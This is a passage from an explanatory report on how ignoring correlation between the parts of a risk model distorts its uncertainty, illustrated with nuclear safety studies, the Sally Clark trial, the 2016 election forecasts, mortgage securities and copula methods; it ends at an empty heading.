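A modeller may hope that splitting a risk into many components will make the result more certain, because the errors will average out. Correlation limits how far they can. For n components with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the variance of the sum is:

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

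Under independence it would be nσ². The true standard deviation is therefore √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times the one the analyst calculates by assuming independence:

| Number of components | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 30 | 1.97 | 3.11 | 3.94 |

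A correlation of 0.1 is too weak to notice in a graph of a few dozen points, and it hardly matters with two components. With 30 components, it nearly doubles the standard deviation of their sum. When a model multiplies its components, the standard deviation of the logarithm grows by the same ratio, so the effect on the final range is larger. For example, if ten lognormal factors are each uncertain by a factor of 5, the 90% range of their product extends a factor of about 160 either side of the median under independence, but about 1,100 with a correlation of 0.1.

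Assuming independence makes the range too narrow because separate errors partly cancel, while a shared error accumulates. For example, an expert who estimates ten factors might make a separate error in each estimate, typically threefold, and a shared error in all of them, typically twofold, because the expert is generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about the subject. In squared natural logarithms, the separate error contributes 1.21 to the variance of each estimate and the shared error contributes 0.48. The shared part is 28% of the total, which is also the correlation between the total errors in any two estimates.

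When the ten estimates are multiplied, the separate errors contribute 10 × 1.21, or about 12, to the variance. The shared error is added ten times in the sum of logarithms, so its variance is multiplied by 10² and contributes 48. The shared error is the smaller source of error in every component, but it accounts for 80% of the variance of the result. Research that reduced only the separate errors would barely improve the result.

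### Two pumps with one unknown failure rate

Apostolakis and Kaplan described a costly form of this mistake in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Suppose a reactor has two identical pumps, and a safety system fails only if both of them fail. Each pump fails with the same probability q, and one pump's failure does nothing to the other. If the analyst knew q, the probability that both fail would be q². But the analyst has only an uncertain estimate of q, and must average q² over its possible values. By the definition of variance:

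mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

If q is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, its mean is 1%, and squaring the mean gives 100 in a million. But q² is either 1 in a million or 361 in a million, which average 181 in a million. The extra 81 in a million is the variance of q. Both pumps have the same q, like the coins from the same faulty mould in the first section, but squaring the mean treats them as if each had its own failure probability, so that one could be reliable while the other was not.

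The error can be much larger when q is very uncertain. If q is lognormal and its logarithm has standard deviation σ, the mean of q² is e^(σ²) times the square of the mean of q. For three pumps, the factor is e^(3σ²).

| 95th percentile of q divided by its median | Understatement with two pumps | Understatement with three pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 3.8 |
| 5 | Factor of 2.6 | Factor of 18 |
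| 10 | Factor of 7 | Factor of about 360 |

The last figure should not be taken literally. It depends on very high values of q, and a lognormal distribution allows values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. But a third identical pump clearly adds less safety than the independent calculation suggests, because the third pump doesn't help if the whole design is worse than the analyst thinks.

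The NRC works through a similar case with numbers from Apostolakis and Kaplan's paper. Two valves are in parallel, and the system fails if neither opens. Each has a mean failure probability of 0.0015. Treating the two probabilities as independent gives a mean system failure probability of 2.3 in a million, when the correct figure is 6 in a million. The assumption of independence also understates the variance by a factor of about 51, and so the standard deviation by a factor of about 7.

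### How nuclear guidance treats the problem

This effect is the state-of-knowledge correlation from the first section. Correcting for it does not account for common-cause failure, in which one physical cause, such as a fire, disables several parts. A model can need a separate correction for each.

In its guidance, last revised in 2017, the NRC tells analysts to group all events whose probabilities come from the same data. Each run of a Monte Carlo simulation should draw one value for each group and use it for every event in that group. Two kinds of pump belong in separate groups if the plant has separate data for them. Analysts must check whether the correlation matters in the most important accident sequences, even in the simplest type of assessment the guidance allows. The NRC notes that this check may take more work than including the correlation.

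Regulators also care about the effect on the mean, because most of the NRC's risk limits apply to mean values. A plant could appear to meet a limit only because its analysts had squared a mean.

Ignoring the correlation between failure rates can also cause errors before the simulation starts. A reactor model may contain a huge number of minimal cut sets, the combinations of failures that cause an accident, so the software discards those below some threshold, such as one in a billion per year. Suppose a combination of two valve failures has a true frequency of 1.3 in a billion per year, but the calculation that assumes independence gives 0.5 in a billion. The software will discard that combination, and the simulation will omit it even if it samples the two valves' failure rates together.

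Correlation often has only a modest effect on the calculated risk for a whole reactor. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the Electric Power Research Institute, a power industry research body, gives rules of thumb. If the 95th percentile of a failure probability is three times its median, pairs of correlated failures can account for up to about 18% of the calculated risk before the correlation raises the total by 10%. The limit falls to about 8% for a ratio of five and 2% for a ratio of ten. The lognormal formula gives similar limits of 18%, 6% and 1.6%.

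In several plant models that EPRI surveyed, the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. EPRI gives two reasons the effect tends to be small. First, when a plant uses its own data for particular groups of equipment, fewer failure estimates share the same data. Second, common-cause failures of similar parts tend to add more to the estimated risk than the correlation does.

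EPRI makes an exception for accidents in which several valves rupture together and reactor coolant escapes through a connected system. According to K. N. Fleming's report for the NRC, *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003), peer reviewers had found that some assessments understated the frequency of large, early releases of radioactivity by a factor of three to ten because they ignored the correlation between valve failures. An error that barely changes the total frequency of core damage can therefore badly distort the estimate for the accidents most dangerous to the public.

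### When independence makes the range too wide

Negative correlation narrows the range instead. Suppose the finance director thinks that criminals send either many small forgeries or a few large ones, so that the number of attempts and the damage per success have a correlation of −0.5. If the chance of success is independent of both, the variance of the product's logarithm falls from 3σ² to 2σ². The 90% range shrinks from a factor of 16 either side of the median to a factor of 10, and the mean falls from 4.2 to 2.6 times the median.

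Negative correlation is common when the analyst knows a total better than its parts. A fire service may know that a town had 500 house fires but not how many began in kitchens. If it overestimates kitchen fires, it must underestimate the rest by the same number. Treating the two estimates as independent would give the total a wide range, even though the service knows it exactly.

Several components can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other, however. If every pair of n components has the same correlation ρ, then 1 + (n − 1)ρ can't be negative, because a variance can't be negative. So ρ can't be below −0.5 for three components or about −0.11 for ten, although it can be as high as 1 for any number.

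Positive correlation itself narrows the range when the result is a difference. The variance of X − Y is:

σₓ² + σᵧ² − 2ρσₓσᵧ

Suppose a city compares two designs for a flood wall. The expected damage under each has a standard deviation of $4 million, mostly because nobody knows how often the river will flood. That uncertainty affects both designs, so the two damage estimates have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between them has a standard deviation of only $1.8 million, but the city would get $5.7 million if it assumed independence, and might wrongly conclude that it couldn't tell which design was better.

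Fleming makes the same point about changes to reactors. An analysis of a change in risk needs to cover only the uncertainties in the accident sequences that the change affects, because the others cancel out. In one case, operators wanted to inspect some repaired pipe welds less often. According to the NRC report, the resulting increase in risk was uncertain by several orders of magnitude, but there was more than 99.9% confidence that it was below the regulator's limit.

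Ratios behave like differences, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. If two risks are each uncertain by a factor of 5 and have a correlation of 0.9, the 90% range for their ratio extends a factor of 2 either side of the median, compared with nearly 10 under independence. An estimator may therefore know fairly well which risk is larger while having little idea how large either one is.

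When two components are positively correlated, assuming independence usually makes the range of results too narrow if the result rises with both, and too wide if it rises with one and falls with the other.

### When correlation hardly matters

Correlations are hard to estimate, so analysts would like to know when they can leave them out. In *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992) looked for rules of thumb for components with normal or lognormal distributions, using standard formulas for combining errors to work out when a better estimate of the correlation would add little precision.

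Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, extended the question to other distribution shapes by adding, multiplying and dividing pairs of normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular components. Correlation had a relatively small effect overall, but changing the shape of a distribution could have a large one. They also note that, in earlier work, correlation had little effect on the main part of the result's distribution unless both the correlation and the variances were large.

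The variance formula leads to the same conclusion for small models. If two lognormal factors are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, their product is uncertain by a factor of 1.8 under independence and 1.9 with a correlation of 0.3. Few decisions would depend on the difference, and checking the two ranges would probably be a better use of an analyst's time.

Correlation also matters less when one component is far more uncertain than the others. For example, if one input is uncertain by a factor of 10 and another by a factor of 1.5, their product is uncertain by a factor of 10.4 if they are independent and 12.6 if their correlation is 0.5. *Limiting the propagation of error in probabilistic risk assessment*, a study of the health risks of mercury from burning coal, found that the most uncertain input largely determined the spread of the results.

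These findings do not apply to every risk model. Bukowski and colleagues studied two components at a time, but a correlation that raises the standard deviation by 14% with two components raises it by 92% with ten. Their findings also concern the main part of the distribution, while people who assess disasters care mostly about the extremes. In the invoice example, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the median unchanged but raises the chance that the expected loss exceeds 1,000 times the median from about 1 in 44,000 to 1 in 500.

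Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) complain in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that risk analysts have applied Smith and colleagues' advice too broadly. They say that the advice was for estimating the means of simple linear functions, and that many risk models are not linear. They add that a small correlation does not always mean a weak relationship. For example, a machine might fail often in extreme cold and in extreme heat but rarely in between. The correlation between temperature and failure rate could then be zero, even though temperature would predict the failure rate well.

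Even a model with the correct correlation can get the extremes wrong, because different patterns of dependence can have the same correlation. Haas (1999) showed in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* that the method used to generate correlated values can substantially change the output.

### Where positive correlation comes from

Components often depend on the same conditions. Ferson and colleagues note that several parts of a machine can fail together because they share a location, vibration, humidity, temperature or manufacturing history. The components of a fraud model can also share a cause. In a recession, more people may attempt fraud, and a firm that has laid off half its accounts department will catch fewer of them. A director who doesn't know whether a recession is coming should therefore treat the number of attempts and their chance of success as correlated.

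Shared data can link components that have no physical connection. If the director takes both the number of forgeries and the average damage from a survey that mainly attracted badly affected firms, both figures will be too high. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) gives a medical example in which researchers estimate several parameters from the same study. In the paper's own example of a decision model, analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence gave narrower ranges of plausible outcomes.

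Having one expert judge every component is another source of correlation. Some people habitually give high probabilities and others low ones, and someone who has just investigated a serious accident may overestimate every step that led to it. Using a different expert for each component helps only if the experts don't share the same habits or evidence.

The most general source of shared error is a worldview. Someone who thinks that institutions usually respond well to danger will expect regulators to notice a new hazard, companies to fix it, and hospitals to cope if companies don't. If that view is wrong, all three estimates are too optimistic. Differences in worldview may explain why the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers were correlated.

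An analyst can't rule out correlation by comparing each component only with the next one in the model. Ferson and colleagues show that X can be independent of Y, and Y of Z, while X and Z always rise and fall together. They also object to assuming independence just because nobody has measured the dependence, since an unmeasured dependence may still exist.

An estimator can check for correlation by asking how a surprise in one quantity would change the estimate of the other. For example, the director might learn that there were four times as many forged invoices as expected. If that would double the estimate of damage per success, and both quantities are lognormal and equally uncertain, the implied correlation between their logarithms is 0.5, because 4 to the power of 0.5 is 2. If the estimate would not change, it is reasonable to treat the two as independent.

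## What happened when independence was assumed in practice?

In four well-documented cases, analysts treated parts of a model as independent or nearly independent, and others later worked out how much difference this made. Each case also involved other errors.

### The trial of Sally Clark

In 1999 an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons. Watkins reports in *Conviction by mathematical error?* that the forensic evidence conflicted and the jury split 10–2. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told the court that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden infant deaths with no known cause) in a family like Clark's was 1 in 73 million. The mathematics magazine *Plus* describes such a family as affluent and non-smoking. Meadow got his figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, an estimate of the chance of one cot death in such a family.

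The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that squaring the probability of one cot death is valid only if cot deaths occur independently within families. Nobody had given the court any evidence that they do, and there were strong reasons to doubt it. Unknown genetic or environmental factors could put some families at much higher risk, so a second death would be more likely after a first. The error was therefore probably large, and it worked against Clark.

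Solicitors Journal's *Learning from the Sally Clark case* uses a chance of 1 in 100 for a second cot death after a first. With that figure, the chance of two in a family like Clark's is about 1 in 850,000 (8,543 × 100), which is 85 times what Meadow's calculation implied.

Some newspapers made a separate mistake by reporting 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. This is the prosecutor's fallacy. Two cot deaths are very rare, but so are two murders, and the jury had to decide which of these rare events had happened. The journal puts the frequency of double infant murder at 1 in 1.65 million families. If these are the only two explanations, and the calculation leaves out all the other evidence, the two errors can be separated:

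| Chance of two cot deaths | Chance that the deaths were natural, using the fallacy | Chance that the deaths were natural, comparing with double murder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 73 million (independent) | 1 in 73 million | 2% |
| 1 in 850,000 (dependent) | 1 in 850,000 | 66% |

Clark still looks guilty if only one error is corrected. The 66% is a rough estimate. The journal uses a higher rate for the first cot death, 1 in 1,300, and reports a 6 in 10 chance that the deaths were natural, although the frequencies it quotes imply 93%.

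The comparison also has to treat both explanations alike. The journal gives a frequency of 1 in 650,000 for a single infant murder. If Meadow had squared that figure too, he would have put the chance of double murder at about 1 in 420 billion, and two cot deaths would have seemed nearly 6,000 times more likely. The philosopher Neven Sesardic argues that the statisticians who intervened in the case also gave problematic advice at each step of the inference.

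The calculation had other faults. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) points out that Meadow used the same data to choose which family characteristics mattered and to estimate the risk for families that had them. Meadow also told the court that two cot deaths in one family would happen by chance once every 100 years, based on about 700,000 births a year. But the 1 in 73 million figure applied only to low-risk families. Squaring the overall risk of 1 in 1,300 gives one case every two or three years, even if the deaths are independent.

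The Court of Appeal at first upheld the conviction and accepted the figure as evidence that double cot deaths are rare. It quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to a possible infection in one of the boys.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study recognized that failures in a reactor could be dependent, but had difficulty quantifying common-cause failure. Where it could not calculate the probability of a joint failure, it often calculated one figure that was probably too low and another that was probably too high, and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product).

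Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, used the example of three neighbouring control rods, which operators insert to stop the nuclear reaction. The study put the chance that one rod fails at about 1 in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures have a cause that disables all three, the chance is one in a million. The geometric mean of these two figures is one in a billion.

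Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind". They called the lower figure absurd and saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who thought the two models equally likely to be right should average their results, which gives about one in 2 million. That is 500 times the study's answer of one in a billion. To get the study's answer, the analyst would have to be 99.9% sure that the rods fail independently.

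This mistake did not make the whole study wrong by a factor of 500. Lewis and colleagues cite a calculation based on 659 reactor-years of operating experience, during which a test found that one emergency shutdown system was not working. The calculation implied a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000 each time a reactor needed to shut down, which is only four to five times the study's estimate.

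A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how one cause can defeat several safety systems. Builders had broken the rules for separating cables, so the fire disabled equipment that was supposed to be independent. The reactor had 11 pressure relief valves. Seven failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours, when their shared supply of compressed air ran out. The study's analysis of the fire treated the time to failure of those four valves as random, which gave a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Workers restored the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

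Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's overall probability of a core meltdown was too high or too low. They thought it had probably underestimated common-cause failures and might have missed some accidents. But it had also made too little allowance for operators' ability to improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry, and had often used cautious assumptions borrowed from regulation.

The reviewers were sure, however, that the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of 5 either way, was too small. They blamed sparse data and poor statistics as well as common-cause failure, but did not offer a replacement figure. For example, the study examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100 without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

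*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the industry contractor Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the study's mean risk estimate was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, but Lewis and colleagues considered the basic method sound and wanted the agency to use it more.

### The beta factor

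Engineers now commonly use a simpler method for common-cause failure. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables every similar component. If each of n components fails with probability q, the probability that all of them fail is approximately:

P(all fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With q at 1 in 100, the formula gives:

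| Number of components | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If β, the share of failures that hit every component at once, is 10%, a second component makes the system about nine times safer, a third makes it another 8% safer, and a fourth adds almost nothing. In *Common Cause Failure*, a set of course notes, the probability that ten components all fail together is 10⁻²⁰ if they are independent, but about 10⁻⁴ if β is 1%. Once shared failures dominate the risk, engineers can reduce it much more by lowering β, for example by buying pumps of different designs or putting them in separate rooms, than by adding components.

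The Reactor Safety Study's upper figure for the control rods was in effect a beta-factor calculation with β set at 1%. The square-root step then reduced that figure by a factor of 1,000.

Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say the beta factor is popular because it is included in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the method's main simplification is to assume that a common cause disables every component in the group. This can be too pessimistic for large groups. For example, a flood might reach only three of ten pumps.

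β is also hard to estimate. Common-cause failures are rare, and data from one plant may not apply to another with a different layout. Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues warned in *IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1989), a report for Greenpeace, that teams studying dependent failures in the same system could get results several orders of magnitude apart. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, but the formula itself shows how much an error in β matters. When the first term dominates, an estimate of β that is ten times too low makes the result ten times too low, however well the analyst knows q.

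### Forecasts of the 2016 US election

Before the 2016 presidential election, which Donald Trump won, several forecasters used much the same polls to estimate Hillary Clinton's chance of winning. The Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, gave Clinton 98% to 99%. The political scientist Drew Linzer gave her 88%, and FiveThirtyEight gave her 71%.

The forecasters mainly disagreed about how far the polls in different states could be wrong in the same direction. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the statewide winner, so a forecast combines about 50 state contests. If the polls share an error, one candidate can gain in every close state at once.

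Trump narrowly won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016. According to Chance's *Epic Fail?*, FiveThirtyEight's polls-only forecast on election morning gave him a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If the three outcomes were independent, his chance of winning all three would be 0.8%. If they were as strongly dependent as possible, it would be 16.5%, the lowest of the three state chances. FiveThirtyEight (2016) explains that its model simulated errors across the country, within regions and among groups such as white evangelicals, and that outcomes in the Midwestern states were highly correlated.

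Wang's method makes the effect of shared error easy to calculate. Two days before the election, Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, estimated that every state poll would have to move 2.6 points towards Trump to make the race a toss-up. Wang then had to judge how large an error shared by all the polls could be, and described that error with a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with thicker tails than usual. Keeping the 2.6-point lead and changing only the size of the error gives these results:

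| Typical size of the shared error | Chance that Clinton wins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 0.8 points | 98% |
| 1.1 points | 95% |
| 2 points | 86% |
| 4 points | 72% |
| 5 points | 68% |

After the election, Wang wrote on the Princeton Election Consortium site that he had set this error below one point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. With the error set to four points, Wang's method gives almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's forecast. Wang said the setting had seemed minor when he chose it in July.

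Wang had some support for the low setting. He had found that the typical error over the previous six presidential elections was only 0.6 points, and he saw no precedent for a five-point error against the leading candidate. But although six elections provide about 300 state results, they provide only six observations of the error that all the states share, which is too few to rule out a large error every few decades.

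Linzer also relied on the 2012 election, when Obama did better than the polls in eight of the 15 closest states and worse in the other seven. In his final forecast, he concluded from this that errors were less correlated across states than people might expect. Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), Linzer's review of the result, found that Trump had beaten the polling averages by an average of five points, and that almost all the errors went the same way.

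The statistician Andrew Gelman made a similar mistake when he combined polls with early-voting figures. Both pointed to a Clinton win, which gave a false feeling of near certainty. His update had ignored correlations in the early-voting data (Gelman 2016, *Election forecasting updating error*).

More realistic correlations would have made the forecasts less certain but would not have corrected the polls. Votamatic points out that every poll-based model, including FiveThirtyEight's, had the same best guess about which states each candidate would win, and that guess was wrong. Linzer suspects that many undecided voters chose Trump at the last minute. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023), from the American pollsters' professional association, considers whether some pollsters erred by assuming that turnout would follow the 2012 pattern, but finds only small and inconsistent effects from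 how pollsters identified likely voters.

A single election is limited evidence about a probability. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance and Wang gave him 1% or 2%, so Trump's win was 15 to 30 times more likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast than under Wang's. This strongly favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast, but it barely distinguishes a 29% chance from 20% or 40%.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

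Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned risky loans into securities that investors considered almost perfectly safe. They pooled many loans and sold claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have nothing left.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the method with two bonds that each pay $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. If p is the chance that one bond defaults and ρ is the correlation between defaults, the chance that both default is:

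p² + ρp(1 − p)

The senior tranche's probability of default is 1% if the bonds default independently, 2.8% if their defaults have a correlation of 0.2, and 10% if they are fully correlated, in which case the tranche is no safer than the bonds.

Banks could then repeat the process with the riskier tranches. In the same example, the junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, which has a probability of 19% if defaults are independent. A bank could pool this tranche with the junior tranche from another pair of bonds to create a new senior tranche that fails only if both junior tranches fail. If all four bonds are independent, that probability is 0.19², or 3.6%, so the new security looks much safer than the original bonds. But if the two junior tranches always fail together, it is 19%, nearly twice the risk of a single bond.

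Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic version with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and defaults in the same pool had a correlation of 0.2. They divided each pool into junior, middle and senior tranches, then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided that in the same way. They assumed throughout that defaults in different pools were unrelated. The table shows the ratings, without plus and minus signs, that the tranches would deserve if one assumption were wrong. AAA is the safest rating, and anything below BBB is "junk".

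| Tranche | As first assumed | Correlation of 0.4 | Correlation of 0.6 | Default probability of 7.5% | Default probability of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, one pool | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Middle, one pool | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Senior, pool of middle tranches | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Middle, pool of middle tranches | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale |

Higher correlation does not change the average loss on a pool, but it shifts some of the expected loss from the junior tranche to the safer ones. Doubling either the correlation or the default probability lowers the senior tranche of a single pool from AAA to A. The middle tranche of the second pool falls further, from AAA to junk if the correlation doubles and below the bottom of the scale if the default probability doubles.

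A lower rating can mean only a small loss. Doubling the default probability cut the expected payment on the original senior tranche by only 0.01%, but halved the expected payment on the middle tranche of the second pool. According to figures Coval and colleagues cite, 55% of these securities by value had other structured securities as collateral by 2006, up from 2.6% in 1998.

The rating agencies' models included correlations between loans, rather than treating them as independent, through a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one. But large-scale lending to subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records) was new, so the agencies had little data on how often such loans would default together. Many of the mortgages came from the same regions and years. When house prices fell, many borrowers in different pools owed more than their homes were worth.

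The other assumptions were also too optimistic. Borrowers' credit quality had declined, so more of them defaulted than expected, and forced sales of homes and other assets reduced what lenders recovered. Incentives may have discouraged caution, since Moody's earned 44% of its revenue in 2006 from rating structured products. Samuelson (2011), in *Why risk analysis fails*, adds that some managers ignored models that were right, and that some firms deliberately misstated their risks. Behaviour that is normally uncorrelated can also become correlated in a crisis, as when everyone rushes to sell (Samuelson, 2011), so a correlation estimated from calm years would miss the change.

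Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of these securities in 2007, and the rating agencies later cut 27 of them to junk. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5. Nobody can say how much of these downgrades and losses came from the error in correlation alone, because more loans defaulted than expected and they also defaulted together.

### What the cases have in common

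Only Meadow assumed complete independence. The reactor analysts, the election forecasters and the rating agencies all allowed for some dependence but underestimated it. Including a correlation in a model therefore gives little protection if its value is a guess.

In each case, the analysts had much better evidence about single events than about joint ones. Researchers could count cot deaths, and engineers could test control rods one at a time, but few families had lost two babies, and several rods had rarely failed in the same reactor. Meadow had data to support 1 in 8,543 as the chance of a first cot death, but none to support using the same figure for a second. Most of the apparent certainty therefore came from assuming that the events were independent.

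The four cases are not a fair sample, because people investigated them after something went wrong or caused an outcry. Wang's state-by-state method came close to the final electoral vote in 2008 and missed only Florida in 2012, and few people asked then whether his estimate of the shared error was too small.

Assuming too much dependence also causes mistakes, but they attract less attention because nobody investigates when a power company buys a backup pump it doesn't need or an investor turns down a safe bond. To find out how often analysts assume too much or too little dependence, researchers would have to choose a set of models before knowing the outcomes and then follow all of them, including the ones that worked.

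## How can dependence between components be modelled or bounded?

If analysts know what cause the components share, they can add it to the model. If they know only how strongly the components move together, or can ask experts to estimate this, they can build that correlation into the simulation. Even if they know nothing about the dependence, they can calculate the highest and lowest results that any dependence would allow.

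### Adding the shared cause

Suppose that a thief who wants a company's money must get hold of an employee's password and then fool the finance department into approving a payment. The company thinks that 20% of attackers are skilled, and that skill helps with both steps:

| Attackers | Share | Would get a password | Would fool the finance department | Would do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 20% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
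| Unskilled | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 14% | 6.4% |

The company first multiplies the two probabilities within each group, which gives 30% and 0.5%. It then averages these, weighted by each group's share: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 6.4%. If it had ignored skill and multiplied the overall figures of 20% and 14%, it would have got 2.8%, less than half the correct answer.

A Monte Carlo simulation first draws the attacker's skill, then draws each component from its distribution for that skill. Skill is a common parent of the two steps in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. Murray and colleagues recommend a common parent when a cause such as skill affects several steps of an attack.

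The calculation assumes that the two steps are independent once the attacker's skill is known. If the company might be careless, which would make both steps easier, some dependence remains until the modeller adds carelessness as another parent. Each yes-or-no cause added to a component doubles the number of conditional probabilities it needs, which rises from 8 with three causes to 1,024 with ten. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that getting the probabilities from specialists for part of one medical model about the oesophagus took about two months, with a two-hour interview every two weeks.

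A shortcut called the leaky noisy-OR needs only one probability for each cause, plus a leak term, so ten causes need 11 numbers instead of 1,024. It assumes that each cause can produce the effect separately. If three causes have probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10% of producing the effect, and the leak term is 5%, the probability of the effect when all three are present is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 52%.

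People may also make more accurate estimates with the shortcut. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Zagorecki and Druzdzel in which people used a simulation to learn how three causes affected an imaginary anti-gravity rock. Their estimates were closest to the observed frequencies when they answered in the leaky noisy-OR form, and furthest away when they estimated every conditional probability directly. But the shortcut is wrong for causes that produce an effect only together, such as a gas leak and a spark.

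Choosing the parent is also a judgement. Touzet and colleagues warn that the diagram is a strong assumption that is hard to validate. The table would look the same if all attackers were equally skilled and there was a 20% chance that the company's security was weak. The probability of a theft would still be 6.4%, but an audit of the company's security would be much more valuable.

### Sampling through a copula

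Murray and colleagues suggest copulas for cases where nobody can identify the shared cause. According to Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution can be split into the separate distributions of its components and a copula, which describes how the components depend on each other. The copula is the joint distribution of the components' values after each value is converted to its percentile in its own distribution. An analyst can therefore change the dependence without changing what the model assumes about any single component.

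The most familiar version, the Gaussian copula, borrows its dependence from correlated bell curves. Take the firm that receives forged invoices. Its finance director has a lognormal distribution for the number of attempts, with a median of 200, and now thinks that the chance of success could equally well be anything from 0% to 4%. The damage per success is fixed at $50,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the simulation works like this:

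1. The computer draws two numbers from standard bell curves that have a correlation of 0.5, for example 1.00 and 0.67.
2. It finds the percentile of each number on the bell curve. These are the 84th and the 75th.
3. It looks up those percentiles in the components' own distributions. The 84th percentile for attempts is about 530 a year, and the 75th percentile for the chance of success is 3%.
4. It combines the values by the model's rule, which gives a loss of about $800,000, and starts again.

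The correlation of 0.5 applies to the bell curves. Analysts often report the rank correlation instead, which is the correlation between the components' percentiles and doesn't depend on the shapes of their distributions. Here it is 0.48.

A correct correlation does not guarantee the right probability of joint extremes. Imagine a different copula, in which a shared cause puts both components at the same percentile 48% of the time, and they are independent the rest of the time. Its rank correlation is also 0.48, but extreme values coincide much more often:

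| If one component is in its top | Chance that the other is too, if independent | With the Gaussian copula | With the shared-cause copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 74% |
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 51% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 48% |

With a Gaussian copula, the chance that one component is extreme when the other is falls towards zero as the values become more extreme, for any correlation below 1. This suits components that move together in ordinary conditions but reach their extremes for separate reasons. It can understate the risk when a crisis would push the components to their extremes together, as happened to mortgages in 2008. The two copulas in the table differ by a factor of nine in the probability that both components are in their top 0.1%.

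Werner and colleagues describe a way to ask experts directly about joint extremes. Arbenz and Canestraro developed it with actuaries, who found the questions easy. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely extreme car claims are in a year of extreme home claims. The experts list what could cause extreme home claims and judge how likely each cause is, given that such claims have occurred, perhaps 70% for a windstorm and 30% for a flood. If a windstorm that severe would also produce extreme car claims 40% of the time, and a flood that severe 60% of the time, the probability is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 46%.

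Modelling ten components with a copula requires 45 pairwise correlations and a choice of copula, and Touzet and colleagues note that the right copula can be hard to select. A copula also doesn't explain the dependence, so although it can reproduce the 6.4% chance of theft in the password example, it can't predict how that chance would change if skilled attackers became more common.

### Asking experts about dependence

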